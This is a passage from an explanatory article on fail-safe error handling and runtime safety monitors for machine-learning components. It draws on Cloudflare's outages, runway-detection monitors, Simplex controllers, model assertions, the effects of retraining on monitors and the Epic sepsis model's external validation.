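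After the December outage, Cloudflare promised "fail-open" error handling, which lets traffic through when a check or security feature fails, whereas "fail-closed" handling blocks it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. By May 2026, Cloudflare had refined this approach so that its systems use the last good configuration where they can, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on which would do less harm for that product.

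The November outage shows why one rule would not suit every product. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can log in to customers' applications, showed an error page to everyone whose login failed. This locked out legitimate users, but letting everyone in would have been worse. When bot scoring fails, it makes sense for most websites to let visitors through, since a few hours of extra bots usually do less harm than a few hours offline.

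### Questions to settle before release

Before release, a team needs to know whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can stop without causing serious harm. A login page has one because it can refuse everybody, but an aircraft in flight does not. Some systems have one only some of the time. A car can safely remain stopped at a red light, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway may cause a crash, so its designers may need a different response for each situation.

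The team also has to check whether the backup shares the fault, as Ariane 5's identical second unit did. Cloudflare's old proxy was different software, but it could not use the bad file properly either. The previous feature file was a better backup because the database query had produced it before the permissions changed. A team can test a backup by giving it the input that made the main component fail.

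Finally, the team should decide who should hear about the failure. A fault can go unnoticed for years if the program keeps running and writes its warnings where nobody looks. Another reader of Aurora's article gave the example of GLib, a library that many Linux programs use. By default, it writes its warnings to a text console and lets the program keep running, but most people start these programs by clicking an icon and never see the console.

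The people who receive the warning must also be able to act on it. During the November outage, Cloudflare's security systems blocked some engineers from using the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill in April 2026.

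## What can be checked in a learned component without a specification

Cloudflare's proxy could reject an oversized feature file because the size limit was a plain number. Nobody could write such a limit for the bot scores that the model computed from a valid file, or for the output of a pedestrian detector.

### A goal stated only by examples

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work with a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They note that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. A pilot recognises a runway at once but could not list the pixel values that make one, since these change with distance, shadows, paint and the surrounding fields. The engineers trained a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable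 numbers, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways, with a rectangle marking the runway in each picture.

Each example specifies the right answer for one picture. Together, the examples don't determine the right answers for a 23rd runway, and many different functions would fit all 6,410 pictures but give different answers for the next one. This is why *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a well-defined specification first among the problems such models bring to safety engineering.

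Engineers can define a good answer exactly, but only by comparing it with the true one. Dario and colleagues divide the area that the predicted and true rectangles share by the total area they cover, and require a result of at least 0.7. If both rectangles are 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right, the result is 4,500 divided by 5,500, or 0.82, and the prediction passes. At 20 pixels, the result is 0.67 and the prediction fails. This test works in the laboratory, where every picture has a true rectangle, but not in flight, where only the predicted rectangle is available.

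### What happens to ordinary checks

Assertions can still check the data going into and out of a model. A model receives and returns tensors, which are blocks of numbers with fixed dimensions. A program can assert that an image tensor has the right dimensions and that its values lie between 0 and 1. These checks take little compute and catch bugs such as a camera driver that delivers values from 0 to 255. But nobody can write the most important assertion, which would check that the rectangle is on the runway.

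An exception handler catches little, because a network doesn't raise an error when given an image it cannot interpret. It does the usual arithmetic and returns an ordinary-looking answer. The answer comes with a confidence score, and a program could treat a low score as an error report, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks are often wrong with high confidence. The scores usually come from rescaling the network's outputs to add up to one, which does not make them reliable probabilities.

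Safety monitors traditionally compare measurements with a rule. To keep an industrial robot from hitting anyone, a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest object. Ferreira and colleagues explain that this is harder for a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, because the laser cannot tell the two apart. A car that stopped for everything would be of little use. A camera image shows the difference, but nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels. They conclude that the monitor has to watch the model that recognises pedestrians.

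### Whether monitors become more or less useful

The case for more monitoring is that testing proves less about a learned component. A programmer can read a sorting routine and see that the same few lines handle every list, but reading a network's weights gives no such assurance. The number of untested inputs is also very large. According to *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020), Tesla's cars would see over 100 times more images in a day than the largest image dataset of the time contained. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into real use.

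This shows that a monitor would be valuable, but building a good one may not be possible, because the lack of known correct answers limits monitoring as well as testing. Naveed and colleagues report that engineers therefore watch for drift, a change in the inputs or predictions since training, as a substitute for measuring errors. Drift is only loosely related to error, since a detector may handle a new kind of picture well and fail on one much like those it trained on.

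Sceptics can point out that many of these monitors are themselves learned. Engineers trust traditional monitors largely because they are simple, and a second network is not simple. If a learned monitor uses the detector's internal values, anything that disturbs the detector may disturb the monitor too. Dario and colleagues give this as the reason their own monitor of this kind did poorly on damaged images. If the monitor is a separate network, it may have learned different features from the same images, as Ferreira and colleagues caution, and then it has no information about where the detector is weak.

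However, a monitor has an easier job than a detector, because it only has to accept or reject an answer. If a detector is wrong on 2 pictures in 100 and a mediocre monitor rejects half of those wrong answers, a wrong answer gets through on only 1 picture in 100. The sceptical argument does rule out multiplying the two failure rates, because the detector and monitor may fail on the same inputs, as independently written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The argument doesn't apply to monitors that are not learned, such as a rule about altitude.

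Others would check the whole system instead of the model. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that trustworthiness is a property of the whole deployed robot or vehicle, not of any model inside it. A misplaced bounding box harms nobody until the vehicle acts on it. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how a car drives, whereas missing a pedestrian can be fatal. A vehicle's behaviour is also easier to specify than a detector's. "Do not hit anything" is a usable requirement even if nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

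To enforce that requirement, though, the monitor needs a distance measurement. If the measurement comes from the camera model, the monitor relies on the component it was meant to guard against. It also needs a safe response when the rule fails, and according to the survey, stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Checking the system is the strongest of these approaches where an independent measurement and a safe response exist, and engineers have a well-tested design for that situation.

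### Simplex: a simple controller guards a complex one

Crenshaw (2008) traces this design, called Simplex, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two sorting routines. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast routine rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast routine.

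That works because a program can recognise a sorted list, but a program often cannot check whether a command from an aircraft's controller is the right one. Sha's solution is to check something easier, which is whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command is carried out. If it could, the system accepts the command without checking whether it is a good choice. If not, the simple controller takes over.

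A monitor can check whether a car would still be able to stop before a stationary obstacle after carrying out a learned controller's command. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The controller outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The car would cover about 2 metres in that time and reach 20.2 metres per second, from which it would need 25.5 metres to stop. The command is therefore acceptable only if the obstacle is more than about 27.5 metres away. If the obstacle is 27 metres away, the monitor must reject the command and brake while the car still has room to stop. A real design would add a margin for slow brakes and measurement errors.

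Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal controller is sophisticated and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Sha sets three conditions for such a design: faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the software that switches between them, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed.

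The same reasoning covers components that nobody could verify, including people. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe even if the patient presses the button too often. Limiting the dose per hour can achieve this without measuring the patient's pain.

### Measuring distance without the learned model

Simplex protects against bad commands, but in the car example that protection depended on measuring the distance to the obstacle correctly. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the design to handle errors in that measurement. They examined four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that the automated system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it, although they do not claim that this always caused the crash.

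Their safety layer uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and an older algorithm that groups nearby points into obstacles by geometry, without identifying what the obstacles are. If the algorithm finds an obstacle in the car's path that the neural network missed, the safety layer intervenes.

Bansal and colleagues give a mathematical argument for leaving out what each obstacle is. Let O₁, O₂ and so on be the regions that the obstacles occupy. A path is free of collisions if the car's position stays outside all of them. This is the same as staying outside their union, O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ ..., so checking the path does not require knowing whether a region contains a lorry or a wall, or where one obstacle ends and the next begins.

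The argument is correct but assumes that the car knows which regions will be occupied in the next few seconds. Classifying an object as a pedestrian rather than a lamp post helps the car predict this, as Bansal and colleagues accept. Without classification, a cautious car has to allow for every way the object might move, and will brake more often than necessary. Ferreira and colleagues raised the same difficulty about lasers.

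In return, engineers can analyse what the algorithm will detect. In a simplified example, Bansal and colleagues suppose that it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar. If a is 0.002 and b is 0.02 metres, the algorithm detects an obstacle 10 centimetres high up to 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second can stop within that distance from about 78 kilometres an hour. If the law required everything on the road to be at least 10 centimetres high, that speed would be the car's limit. Nobody can derive such a limit for a neural network from good results on test pictures alone. However, the guarantee covers only missed obstacles and holds only under stated conditions, including that data always arrives on time. Bansal and colleagues tested the response in simulation, with faults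 they introduced deliberately.

Landing suits this approach well. Satellite navigation and an altimeter measure the aircraft's position without the camera, so a monitor can compare that measurement with the camera-based estimate. If they disagree too much near the ground, the aircraft can climb away and try again, which doesn't require finding the runway in an image. Many systems have no such fallback. Ferreira and colleagues report that vehicles which rely on vision usually hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. Handing back control is dangerous if the driver cannot react in time, and so is braking hard on a motorway.

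### Outputs that contradict one another

A program can sometimes tell that two answers cannot both be right, even without knowing the right answer. Kang and colleagues call rules that do this kind of check "model assertions". In one of their examples, a detector finds a car in one video frame, misses it in the next, and finds it again in the third. The middle frame is probably wrong, because cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second. A programmer can write this rule without defining what a car is.

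Their other rules draw on different kinds of knowledge. A model that reads heart recordings should not switch rapidly between diagnosing an irregular rhythm and a normal one, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for the diagnosis. The identity assigned to a television presenter's face should not change within a scene. In a self-driving car, objects that the lidar model finds should also appear in the camera model's output. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code, and the rules caught high-confidence errors that a check on the confidence score would have missed.

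A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not always what. If lidar and camera disagree, the rule does not show which one is wrong. Kang and colleagues' sample code also counts only lidar objects that the camera model missed, so an imaginary object in the camera's output would not trigger it. The rule about vanishing cars cannot fire until the third frame. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in that extra tenth of a second. The rule can also fire wrongly if a car passes behind a signpost.

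The more serious gap is that consistent errors pass. If a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, its outputs don't contradict each other. Developers also tend to write these rules after noticing a particular mistake, as Kang and colleagues did with the flickering cars, so the rules are best at catching errors somebody has already seen. The rule that objects persist can also catch errors nobody foresaw, but it is a much weaker condition than requiring the detector to find every car.

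### Domain, distribution and model scope

Dario and colleagues sorted monitors for learned components into three types by what they test, and built one of each for the runway detector.

The first monitor checks whether the component is within its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. For the runway detector, these include daylight, good weather, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position inside an imaginary cone that leads down to the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with similar limits on its angle of descent and its tilt. The monitor compares readings from other instruments with these limits and does not use the image. Nobody made this kind of comparison between Ariane 5's trajectory and the range of its 16-bit integer.

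Such rules are simple enough to verify, but they can cover only conditions that an instrument can measure. The dataset had no information about weather, so the monitor checked only the cone. Where engineers cannot write the boundary down, they may be able to learn it. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) describes learned monitors that predict from a series of observations whether a vehicle is about to leave its domain, which could give the vehicle time to respond.

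An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training picture: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixel values are. For each property they found the range that covered nearly all the pictures, and the monitor rejects a new picture if any of the four falls outside its range. If each range excluded 1% of ordinary pictures and the properties were independent, the monitor would reject about 4% of ordinary pictures. It would also miss anything unusual that keeps all four properties within their ranges, such as a lorry parked on the runway.

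The third type concerns model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is accurate enough. The limits of this set can't be determined without knowing all the right answers, so the monitor looks for signs of failure in the model itself. For each correct detection in training, it records the values in the network's last layer before the output. It then sorts these values into groups and notes the range of each group. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values fall outside all of these ranges. Consistency rules also belong to this type because they check the model's output.

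The table gives an invented picture for each type that it would catch and the others would miss.

| Picture | Design domain monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor | Model scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the runway from 6 degrees to one side | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| View from the normal path, speckled by a faulty camera | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Clear view from the normal path, but the detector marks a taxiway | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

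In the first case, the detector may have found the runway correctly, but the monitor rejects the picture because the engineers never claimed that the detector works from that position. In the second, the instruments report a normal position, but the speckles change the number of edges in the picture. The model scope monitor accepts the picture because the network's values happen to stay within their usual ranges, even though its rectangle is wrong. In the third, the position and picture are both ordinary, and only the network's unusual internal values reveal the mistake. If those values had also looked normal, all three monitors would have accepted the taxiway.

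This implementation also has nothing to check when the detector draws no rectangles, because it only examines the values behind each one drawn. A simple rule could fill this gap by treating an empty output as an error whenever the aircraft is inside the approach cone on a clear day, since a runway should then be in view.

Researchers often call monitors that read a network's internal values "out-of-distribution" monitors, but Dario and colleagues count them as model scope monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from a strange picture or from a misreading of an ordinary one. The distinction also matters for repairs, since a strange picture may call for more training data, while a misreading may point to a fault in the model. Training data also doesn't match the approach cone by default. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures in the original dataset lay inside the cone, and the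 engineers had to remove the rest before training.

### Monitors for rules that change

All these monitors test fixed conditions, but operators may want to change the rules after release. A delivery robot might have to stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians on one job, and on another also reach its goal within a certain time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can check new rules from camera images without retraining.

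The monitor turns each condition into a number that is positive when the condition holds. For a minimum distance of 1 metre, the number is the actual distance minus 1. If the distances now and at the four previous steps were 1.9, 1.6, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 metres, the rule "always at least 1 metre" scores 0.3, the lowest of the five results. A rule that something must have happened at some point in a period scores the highest result from that period. To join two rules with "and", the monitor takes the lower score, and for "or" the higher. Joining the distance rule to one that scores 0.6 with "and" therefore gives 0.3.

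The robot has to estimate these numbers from images, and an estimate that is too high could hide a violation. To measure this error, the researchers ran the monitor on 1,000 further simulated episodes in which they knew the true positions. In the stricter of their two methods, they scaled the errors to make different quantities comparable, recorded the largest overestimate in each episode, and used the 901st smallest of these as a safety margin. In a new episode of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that no estimate is too high by more than the margin. Taking the lowest or highest of several numbers never enlarges the error, so one margin covers every combination of rules. If the margin in the example is 0.4, the guaranteed score is 0.3 minus 0.4, or -0.1. The monitor then reports that it is uncertain, although the robot has kept its distance.

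This flexibility depends on choices the team makes in advance. In the simulated crossroads, the researchers chose seven quantities, including the distance to pedestrians and progress towards the goal, and five periods, the longest reaching back 16 steps. Each pairing of a quantity and a period can use "always" or "at some point", which gives 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 basic rules that operators can combine with "and" and "or". A second version of the monitor estimates only the seven current values and stores them, so it can also handle unlisted periods that reach back no further than 16 steps. Neither version can check a quantity the team left out. For example, a rule about whether a pedestrian is looking at the robot would need new training data and a new margin.

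Because these rules concern distances and speeds, people can write them exactly. The network that estimates those quantities from images has no specification, and the 90% guarantee for its estimates holds only in conditions like those of the 1,000 episodes. If no episode included snow, the margin may be too small on the first snowy day, and the monitor could certify a distance that the robot had not kept. The team would need a separate out-of-distribution monitor to warn them that the guarantee no longer applied.

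## How well monitors work, and what retraining and reuse do to them

A monitor that warns of unusual inputs helps only if those are the inputs on which the model fails. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) warned that good results at spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety. Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs and often handle unusual ones correctly.

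### Familiar pictures and wrong answers

To test this, the researchers mixed each of three public image collections with nine sets of unusual pictures. Some sets showed objects the network had never learned, some had ordinary pictures made brighter, blurrier or coarser, and others had pictures altered to fool the network. Testing two network designs on each mix gave 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which set each picture came from, they could simulate a perfect monitor that rejected every unusual picture and accepted every familiar one. In most tests, even this monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It also rejected many correct answers on the altered pictures.

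The share of errors a monitor catches depends on how common unusual pictures are. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 familiar pictures wrong and fails on every unusual one. If the test also contains 1,000 unusual pictures, a monitor that flags all of them and no familiar ones catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If there are only 50 unusual pictures, it catches 50 of 100 errors, or 50%. Unusual pictures are presumably rarer in ordinary use than in a test built to contain them, so real monitors may do worse than their test results suggest.

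The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed when they tested for catching the network's errors instead of the usual task of detecting unusual pictures. One monitor, which checks whether a network's internal values stay within recorded ranges, caught the largest share of errors, but the usual test did not show this. A team that keeps only the monitor that scores best on the usual test could therefore drop one that catches more errors.

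### Three monitors on runway pictures

Dario and colleagues counted errors when they tested their runway detector's three monitors on 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on about 20% of the pictures. The table gives their results per 1,000 pictures, rounded. Its last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many errors a team would catch by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

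| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers left | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Design domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| Design domain and model scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 56 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

All three monitors together removed about half of the errors, but they also rejected 311 correct answers, and 18% of the 592 answers they accepted were still wrong. The model scope monitor, which reads the network's internal values, was the only one that did much better than chance by itself. The design domain monitor's weak result is understandable, since its job is to reject pictures taken from outside the approach cone, whether or not the answer is right.

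With 1% limits, the out-of-distribution monitor should have rejected about 4% of ordinary pictures, but it rejected 19%, probably because the 79 new runways vary more than the 22 in the training set. Adding it to the other two monitors caught 23 more errors but also rejected 108 more correct answers. Rejecting the same number of the remaining pictures at random would also have caught 23 errors.

On the evidence of the ordinary test alone, a team could reasonably drop the out-of-distribution monitor. Dario and colleagues then damaged the pictures in five ways, at three strengths, to imitate bad weather and faulty cameras. With the strongest random speckling, the detector was wrong on 816 pictures in 1,000. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected all of them, whereas the model scope monitor caught only 47 of the errors. The out-of-distribution monitor is therefore useful almost entirely in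 conditions that the ordinary test left out, and whether to keep it depends on how often cameras fail or fog occurs.

The monitor doesn't handle every kind of image damage well, though. With a medium frosted-glass effect, it caught 60 of 386 errors. With mild speckling, it rejected 998 pictures in 1,000, although the detector was right on 681 of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

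### Predicting the danger instead

A strange input may also lead to a wrong answer that does no harm. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They trained a small neural network on a standard exercise, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted the system as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole leaned less than 12 degrees and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre.

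In many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training, yet the system stayed well within its limits. A monitor for unusual inputs would have raised false alarms in those settings. The network did perform worse as gravity increased and for some pole lengths, so unusual conditions were sometimes a good reason for an alarm.

Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts the danger itself. In one of their simulations, a model car drives down a corridor guided by 21 laser beams. The monitor predicts the car's next five positions and finds the smallest distance to a wall. It scores that distance much as Hoxha and colleagues' monitor does, subtracting the required minimum of 0.3 metres and a margin for error, and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

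The margin adapts to recent errors. The monitor sets it so that only a fraction δ of past errors were larger, with 10% as the target. After each prediction it updates the fraction:

new δ = δ + 0.005 × (0.1 − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. An error beyond the margin lowers δ by 0.0045, which widens the margin. An error within the margin raises δ by 0.0005. Nine such increases offset one decrease, so in the long run about one error in ten exceeds the margin, even if conditions change.

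The guarantee is weak over short periods. After T predictions, it allows the share with errors beyond the margin to be as high as 0.1 + 21/T. The model car's longest runs lasted 200 steps, for which the limit is 20.5%, about twice the 10% target. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so the monitor could meet it while making most of its mistakes at sharp corners, where warnings are most needed.

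When five of the 21 beams failed, the monitor with no margin warned of 48% of the dangerous approaches to a wall. The adaptive margin raised this to 56%. Retraining the predictor on runs where it had made large errors raised it to 94%, though about a quarter of the alarms were then false. Most of the improvement came from data collected after the beams had failed, which a team would not have the first time this happened. The monitor was also given the exact positions of the car and the walls. A real one would have to estimate these from sensors, perhaps including the damaged one.

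### Time and memory

These monitors can take much more computation than a range check. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, timed three of them on a laptop processor, along with a small network that classified pictures such as traffic signs. One monitor tries to reconstruct the picture, one checks the network's internal values, and one adjusts and checks the network's confidence score.

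| Monitor | Time to classify a picture | Time to monitor it | Memory for the network | Memory for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs the picture | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 3.8 MB | 98.9 MB |
| Checks internal values | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 4.3 MB | 6.4 MB |
| Checks adjusted confidence | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 2.0 MB | 1.5 MB |

The monitors took 25 to 35 times as long as the network, or about 96% of the total time. That share is high partly because the network was tiny, with about 100,000 parameters. If a larger detector took 50 milliseconds and the monitor still took 25, the monitor would add 50% to the detector's running time. But some monitors take longer as the network grows, so the overhead could be higher.

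A camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, which is enough for two of these monitors but not for the one that reconstructs pictures. That monitor also used far more memory because it needed a separate model of about 2.3 megabytes for each of 43 kinds of traffic sign.

Ferreira and colleagues found that, across 79 test sets, the monitors were no more accurate overall than random guessing. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right, 0 means no better than chance and -1 means always wrong. There were exceptions, such as the monitor that reconstructs pictures, which scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow. But on ordinary traffic signs, the network alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor cut this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors rejected so many correct answers. These are early monitors and the benchmark is five years old, but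 the runway results suggest that rejecting correct answers is still the main drawback.

Simple monitors can require very little computation. Before the runway detector runs, its design domain monitor compares six readings with their limits, which takes almost no time. The monitor rejected about a fifth of the test pictures, and skipping the detector on those would save more computation than the monitor used.

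### When a better controller makes a worse vehicle

All these results describe a monitor paired with one version of a model, but developers often retrain their models. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a case where improving the model while keeping the same monitor did not make the system safer.

The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor, built without machine learning, used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and braked hard if a crash was close. At each stage, the network drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, each lasting until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed every trip exactly, but let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They compared the two runs to see which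 crashes the monitor prevented.

The biggest setback came between the second and fifth stages, in traffic with twice as many vehicles as usual. The table gives the results per 1,000 kilometres of driving.

| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 690 | 510 |
| Share the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes prevented | about 518 | 306 |
| Crashes left | about 172 | 204 |

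The extra training reduced the network's own crashes by 26% but increased the whole car's crashes by 18%. To keep the car as safe as before, the monitor would have had to prevent at least 66% of the retrained network's crashes.

Terrosi and colleagues explain that the earlier network mostly made mistakes that the monitor could correct. Training removed many of these, so the monitor could handle a smaller share of the mistakes that remained. This explains why the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes, but it does not fully explain why the car crashed more often. Suppose, for example, that the monitor catches 90% of easy errors, such as driving straight at a parked lorry, and 10% of hard ones, such as turning into the path of a fast car.

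| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74% | 26 |
| Training removes easy errors | 40 | 20 | 60 | 63% | 22 |
| Training removes easy errors and adds hard ones | 40 | 30 | 70 | 56% | 31 |

If training only removes errors, the monitor's success rate can fall while the system becomes safer, as in the middle row. The system gets worse only if the network makes more hard errors, or if errors of the same kind become harder to catch. A network that has learned to drive faster through gaps might do both. Engineers should therefore look at the number of errors left over rather than the monitor's success rate alone.

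The experiment has limits. The fifth version crashed more often than the second at all four traffic levels, but in the lightest traffic the difference was only 4%, which could be chance with 600 trips per version. The researchers trained only one network, and it drove terribly throughout. With the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that such a reversal can happen and make no claim about how often it happens in real cars. They also left out crashes that a monitor might cause by braking for no reason.

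### Why each new version needs another test

The result undermines a shortcut for showing that a car is safe, in which engineers test the monitor once and then multiply the share of crashes it misses by the crash rate of each new network. This would take much less testing than measuring the crash rate of the whole car every time. Using the second network's monitor results for the fifth network, averaged over all traffic levels, would have predicted 107 crashes per 1,000 kilometres, but the actual figure was 174.

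This monitor used its own sensor and no information about the network, yet its success rate still depended on which network was driving. A monitor that reads a network's internal values depends on the network more directly. If engineers retrain the runway detector, for example, the same picture produces different internal values, and the ranges stored by its model scope monitor may no longer be valid. The team has to record new ranges before it can test the monitor.

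The same conclusion follows from Guérin and colleagues' definition of a perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. If a model misreads pictures A and B, its perfect monitor rejects both. If retraining corrects A but breaks C, the old monitor now rejects a correct answer on A and accepts a wrong one on C. The monitor has become worse, although it hasn't changed and the model makes the same number of mistakes.

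Old recordings can only partly replace new tests, because a retrained controller drives differently and gets into different situations. The new tests also need many failures, since even with 600 crashes, an estimate that the monitor prevents 60% of them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A car good enough to sell would take far too long to produce 600 near-crashes on the road, so most of this testing has to happen in simulation, which may leave out some of the hard errors. The effort this testing takes is a reason to retrain less often or to combine several small updates into one.

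Without such tests, a team could misjudge whether it still needs the monitor. In Terrosi and colleagues' tests in heavier traffic, the car crashed more often after the extra training, and switching the monitor off would have raised the number of crashes from 204 to 510 per 1,000 kilometres. But the monitor also prevented 41% fewer crashes than before the extra training, so engineers who counted only its successful interventions might have decided that the network hardly needed it any more.

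### A sepsis model in a new hospital

An unchanged model can also become less reliable when its surroundings change. A hospital that buys a trained model relies on its patients, equipment and record-keeping being similar to those where the developers collected their data. Much of this dependence never appears in a specification, just as nobody declared the limit on Ariane's horizontal bias.

Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sells the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83%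 of the time. The figure at Michigan was 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total, and 88% of its alerts were false. The move to Michigan may not explain the whole gap, since Epic and the researchers could have counted sepsis cases differently. A hospital would also need to know about any such difference before relying on Epic's figures.

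The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is, so it can differ between hospitals even when the model works equally well. About 7% of the Michigan stays involved sepsis. Suppose another hospital has a rate of 2%, and the model still flags 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of the others. Out of 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag 66 and wrongly flag 1,666. Only one alert in 26 would be right, compared with about one in eight at Michigan, and staff might well start ignoring the alerts.

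Unwritten assumptions can be harder to spot. Suppose doctors at the original hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect an infection. A model trained there may learn to treat the order itself as a sign of sepsis. At a hospital that gives every patient the test on arrival, the order is no longer evidence of sepsis, but a range check would miss the problem because every value in the record is still valid. The hospital could discover it by running the model silently on its own patients for a few months and comparing its alerts with the eventual diagnoses.

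### Failure rates by situation

Engineers call this kind of silent trial "shadow mode". It can also show the conditions in which a model fails, which an overall success rate may hide. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a component's design domain into situations, such as "clear and daytime" or "foggy and dawn or dusk", and estimating the failure rate in each.

They tried it on a network that finds people and vehicles in pictures taken from cars. For each labelled person in each picture, they counted whether the network found or missed them. Let r be the number found in a situation and s the number missed. The estimated chance of finding a person is then

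(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent a starting assumption of 50%. As evidence accumulates, that assumption matters less, and a separate figure for uncertainty, 2 / (r + s + 2), shrinks from 1 towards 0.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
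| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65% looks very certain, but it is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. Only 22 people appeared in those conditions, so the true chance of detecting a person could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even that range may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 22 people were independent trials, and several may come from the same picture, in the same fog.

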